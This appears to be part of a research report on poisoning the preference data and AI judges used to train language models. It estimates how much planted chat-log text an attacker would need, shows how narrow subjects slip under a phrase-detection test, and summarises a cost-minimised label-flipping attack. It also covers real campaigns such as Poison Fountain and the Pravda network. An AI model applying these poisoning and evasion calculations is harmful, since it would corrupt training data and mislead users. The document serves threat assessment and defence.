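An attacker who plants text in public chat logs loses some of it at every step between the log and the trained model. Nobody has measured the total loss, but multiplying plausible survival rates for each step gives a rough estimate of how much text the attacker would have to plant.

### An estimate for chat logs

Suppose a developer draws 60,000 prompts at random from a million logged conversations and makes one preference pair from each. An attacker has planted conversations designed to get a marker into some answers. All the rates in the table are assumptions, and the last two are the same as in the earlier example with 100 planted prompts.

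| Step | Assumed rate | From 1,000 planted | From 20,000 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation passes cleaning | 50% | 500 | 10,000 |
| The developer draws its prompt | 6% | 30 | 600 |
| Only one of the two answers has the marker | 50% | 15 | 300 |
| The judge picks that answer | 60% | 9 | 180 |
| Wins minus losses | | 3 | 60 |

A thousand planted conversations therefore supply 30 pairs, or 0.05% of the dataset, and 600 pairs take 20,000 conversations. The lowest poison rates in published attacks, 0.3% to 0.5%, would be 180 to 300 pairs here, and those attackers chose the pairs and set the labels. Sanderson and colleagues' 1.5% would be 900 pairs that all push the same way. If losing pairs cancel winning ones, a net gain of 900 pairs would take 300,000 planted conversations, and the survivors would make up about 15% of the log.

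The draw rate may be higher than an attacker would actually get. At the rate estimated earlier for Olmo 3's preference data, just under 1%, getting 600 pairs would take about 127,000 conversations. Olmo 3's fine-tuning stage used ten times as many WildChat prompts, but no judge compares answers at that stage.

The phrase test described earlier could miss an attack this size. Winning 180 of 300 pairs gives a z-score of about 3.5, but an investigator who doesn't already suspect a particular phrase needs a score of about 5.5.

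A stronger attack would be easier to detect. To match the 200 poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker would need a net gain of 200 pairs. At a 60% win rate, the attacker would have to plant about 67,000 conversations, and the test would give a z of 6.3. At 80%, the attacker would need only 22,000, but z would rise to 11. Many developers may never run the test, though.

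### Choosing a narrow subject

A planted claim or recommendation competes with ordinary preference pairs on the same subject, which train the model toward something else. An attacker therefore has an advantage on subjects that few people ask about. A stock phrase doesn't face this competition because ordinary pairs don't contain it.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 ordinary pairs about running shoes and 10 about boot wax. Thirty planted pairs would make up about 3% of the pairs if they were about running shoes, but 75% if they were about boot wax. They would also be hard to detect with the phrase test. Even if only one answer in each planted pair had the marker and the marked answer won all 30, z would be √30, or about 5.48, just under the threshold.

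Choosing a narrow subject removes competition from genuine examples, but a model may still need a minimum number of planted examples to learn anything, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Getting 200 preference pairs about boot wax would take about 6,700 planted conversations. Half of those would survive cleaning, and the log would otherwise hold about 170 conversations on the subject. A developer who compared the number of prompts per subject from month to month would see the jump.

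The attacker also gains less, since few people will ask the finished model about boot wax. Such an attack would suit a company that sells boot wax, but not someone who wants to change a model's general behavior.

### What each route asks of the attacker

The table compares three routes. Most of its entries are rough judgments, because nobody has measured them.

| | Prompts in public chat logs | A published dataset | Pages for a judge that searches the web |
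|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Which logs developers use | What data developers are short of | What the judge will search for |
| Cost | Tens of thousands of messages | Making a dataset good enough to become popular | About 100 pages in the earlier example, plus the work of getting them into the search results |
| Delay | Perhaps a year or more | Months, until a developer adopts it | Days, if a developer happens to be collecting evidence |
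| Control | Low, since other models write the answers and a judge labels them | High over the text, and over the labels if the developer keeps them | High over the evidence, none over the answers |
| Chance of being noticed | Low for a small attack, higher for a strong one | Anyone can inspect the data, though few may do so closely | Low in the finished pairs, higher if the developer saved the pages |

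Typing 20,000 messages at one a minute would take 333 hours. A script would be faster but would need many IP addresses to avoid an obvious pattern.

### What control of the labels would save

Someone who sets the labels, such as a dishonest annotator, has no losing pairs to cancel and can choose the labels that matter most. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculated how few labels such an attacker would have to flip.

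They start with a simplified reward model. A fixed network turns each answer into a list of n numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. For pair *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let θᵢ be the probability that the label favors the first answer. The labels affect the trained weights only through the total

Σ θᵢ dᵢ

Two sets of labels with the same total therefore produce the same reward model. An attacker who already has a set of bad labels that works, θᴬ, can look for a cheaper set that stays closer to the honest labels, θᴼ:

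minimize Σ |θᵢ − θᵢᴼ| subject to Σ θᵢ dᵢ = Σ θᵢᴬ dᵢ and 0 ≤ θᵢ ≤ 1

If length is the only feature, flipping one pair whose winner was 300 tokens longer changes the total by 300, the same as flipping three pairs whose winners were each 100 tokens longer, so the attacker flips the one pair. With thousands of features, such swaps are harder to find, and they reliably exist only when there are more pairs than features.

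Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. On a dataset of 73,907 pairs, the method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips, depending on the model. On HH-RLHF, with 160,800 pairs, it needed 20% to 30% fewer. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training pairs. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. For the model with the largest reduction in flips, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%.

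Even after a 30% reduction, this method needs about 5,600 label flips on HH-RLHF, so the attack is still large. It also requires the labeled dataset, knowledge of the reward model's features, and the ability to flip labels, none of which an outsider has. The result matters more to developers who hire annotators, because it shows that someone with that access could succeed with a lower poison rate than published experiments used.

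### People who are already trying

Poison Fountain, the service whose faulty code passed most data filters, started in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it gives website owners hidden links to put in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to code with logic errors. Its organizers say they want to damage machine intelligence, which they consider a threat to humanity. One of them told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies.

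Volunteers have built tools around the service. One of them, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, is a plugin that puts the service's text on pages of a discussion forum. By default, the plugin adds those pages to the site's list of areas that crawlers should skip, so only crawlers that ignore the list would collect them.

The documented effect is small so far. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and similar tools in Common Crawl, all on three sites. They did not show that any of this text had changed a model. Among 931,640 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI, they identified 3,312 about actions against AI, and only 151 concerned data poisoning. Most of the rest were about disguising artwork, detecting AI-written essays and similar actions. Their categories cover crawling, pretraining data, retrieval and AI agents, but not preference data or judges, so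 they might not have distinguished an attack on a judge from other attacks.

A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning has had a more visible success. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts satire.

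That episode does not show that anyone poisoned a model's training, because a search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, and the error disappeared once somebody corrected it. Neither Poison Fountain nor the Reddit group appears to target AI judges, and no known real attempt has targeted them.

### State propaganda

Governments have far more money and patience than volunteers, and at least one network of Russian propaganda sites, the Pravda network, seems to be aimed at chatbots. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of their training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that mostly copy material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that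 the network was probably meant to influence chatbots instead of human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

Estimates of its effect differ. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) later tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions, asked from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to gaps in the available information, not to grooming.

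A larger study from November 2026, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the rate did not rise before the vote. The covert campaign seems to have added little to what ordinary state media already achieved.

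Models seem more vulnerable on obscure subjects. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested questions that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets barely do, such as whether Russia had captured a particular village. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude added a caveat or contradiction to 60% of those, and Mistral to 20%. The researchers chose questions they expected to cause trouble, so the 70% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it supports the idea that planted material does best where nothing competes with it. Blocking 191 known sites almost entirely removed them from Claude's search results, but its answers agreed with the false claim about as often as before (13 of 34 answers with the block, 10 without it).

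These studies concern what assistants find when they search. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that state media can also change a model through training. They continued training Llama-2-13b on Chinese state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In CulturaX, a public training corpus, 1.64% of the Chinese documents already match such text. In a real pretraining run, though, other text would dilute those 6,400 documents much more than in this experiment.

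State media's share of web text is higher in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web corpus, but less than 1% of the English pages in every year studied. A judge that learned from such text might favor a government's account when comparing two answers in that language. Nobody has tested this, and Waight and colleagues measured only what their models wrote.

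### Easier ways to get the same result

Most people who want to influence AI systems want quick results, and false web pages can provide them. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly got it from web search rather than training, because it appeared so quickly.

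Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers have been spamming a Reddit group for biohackers to influence AI answers. A seller can check ChatGPT's answers the next day and reword the spam if it didn't work. If the seller planted the same praise in a chat log, it would have to wait for the log to be released and for someone else to train a model on it. Even then, it couldn't tell whether a mention of its product came from the planted text.

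If the developer trains on user feedback, an attacker who wants to change a model's training could vote on its answers instead, like Hillel and colleagues' attacker. If 3% of the votes reached the training data, as with the planted conversations in the first table, the attacker would need about 6,700 votes to add 200 poisoned examples, instead of 67,000 planted conversations.

### Open projects and private ones

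An open project such as Olmo 3 is easier to attack than a closed one because it publishes its sources, judge and prompts. It also publishes its preference pairs, so after each release an attacker can search them for the planted text, see which answers won, and improve the next attempt. Defenders can search the same pairs, but they don't know what text to look for.

Large closed developers have many more users, so an attack on one of their models would be worth more. But the attacker would have to guess which public data they use, if any, and could learn the result only by questioning the finished model. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on a popular dataset may be the easiest victim, since it is unlikely to have anyone checking the data. Faults in open data can also spread from one organization to another, as when the scoring error in UltraFeedback passed into the data for Zephyr.

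### Is it worth anyone's effort?

The main argument against worrying is that attackers have little incentive. Sellers and propagandists get faster and more certain results from search. The attacker in the first table writes 20,000 messages for a net gain of 60 pairs, and if the judge picked the marked answer 40% of the time instead of 60%, the same work would train the model away from the marker. The attacker wouldn't find out until the model was released. The developer can also unknowingly spoil the attack by changing the judge, drawing prompts from another source, or having the model in training write all the answers.

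One reason for concern is that other attackers can do more than that first one, who can only write prompts. Somebody who publishes a popular dataset can supply thousands of answers at once, and an attacker who misleads a judge that searches leaves behind pairs that look ordinary. Outsiders also lose little if they fail, so many people can try. If 20,000 of the Reddit group's 46,000 followers each typed one prompt into a public chatbot, the conversations would vary in wording and come mostly from different addresses, so a limit on prompts per address would not stop them.

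The absence of known attacks on judges is only weak reassurance, because few people have looked for one and a small one would be hard to detect. But the absence fits what the groups do now. The rabies story appeared in a search summary where everyone could see it, whereas a group that planted prompts in a chat log might wait a year and have no visible result.
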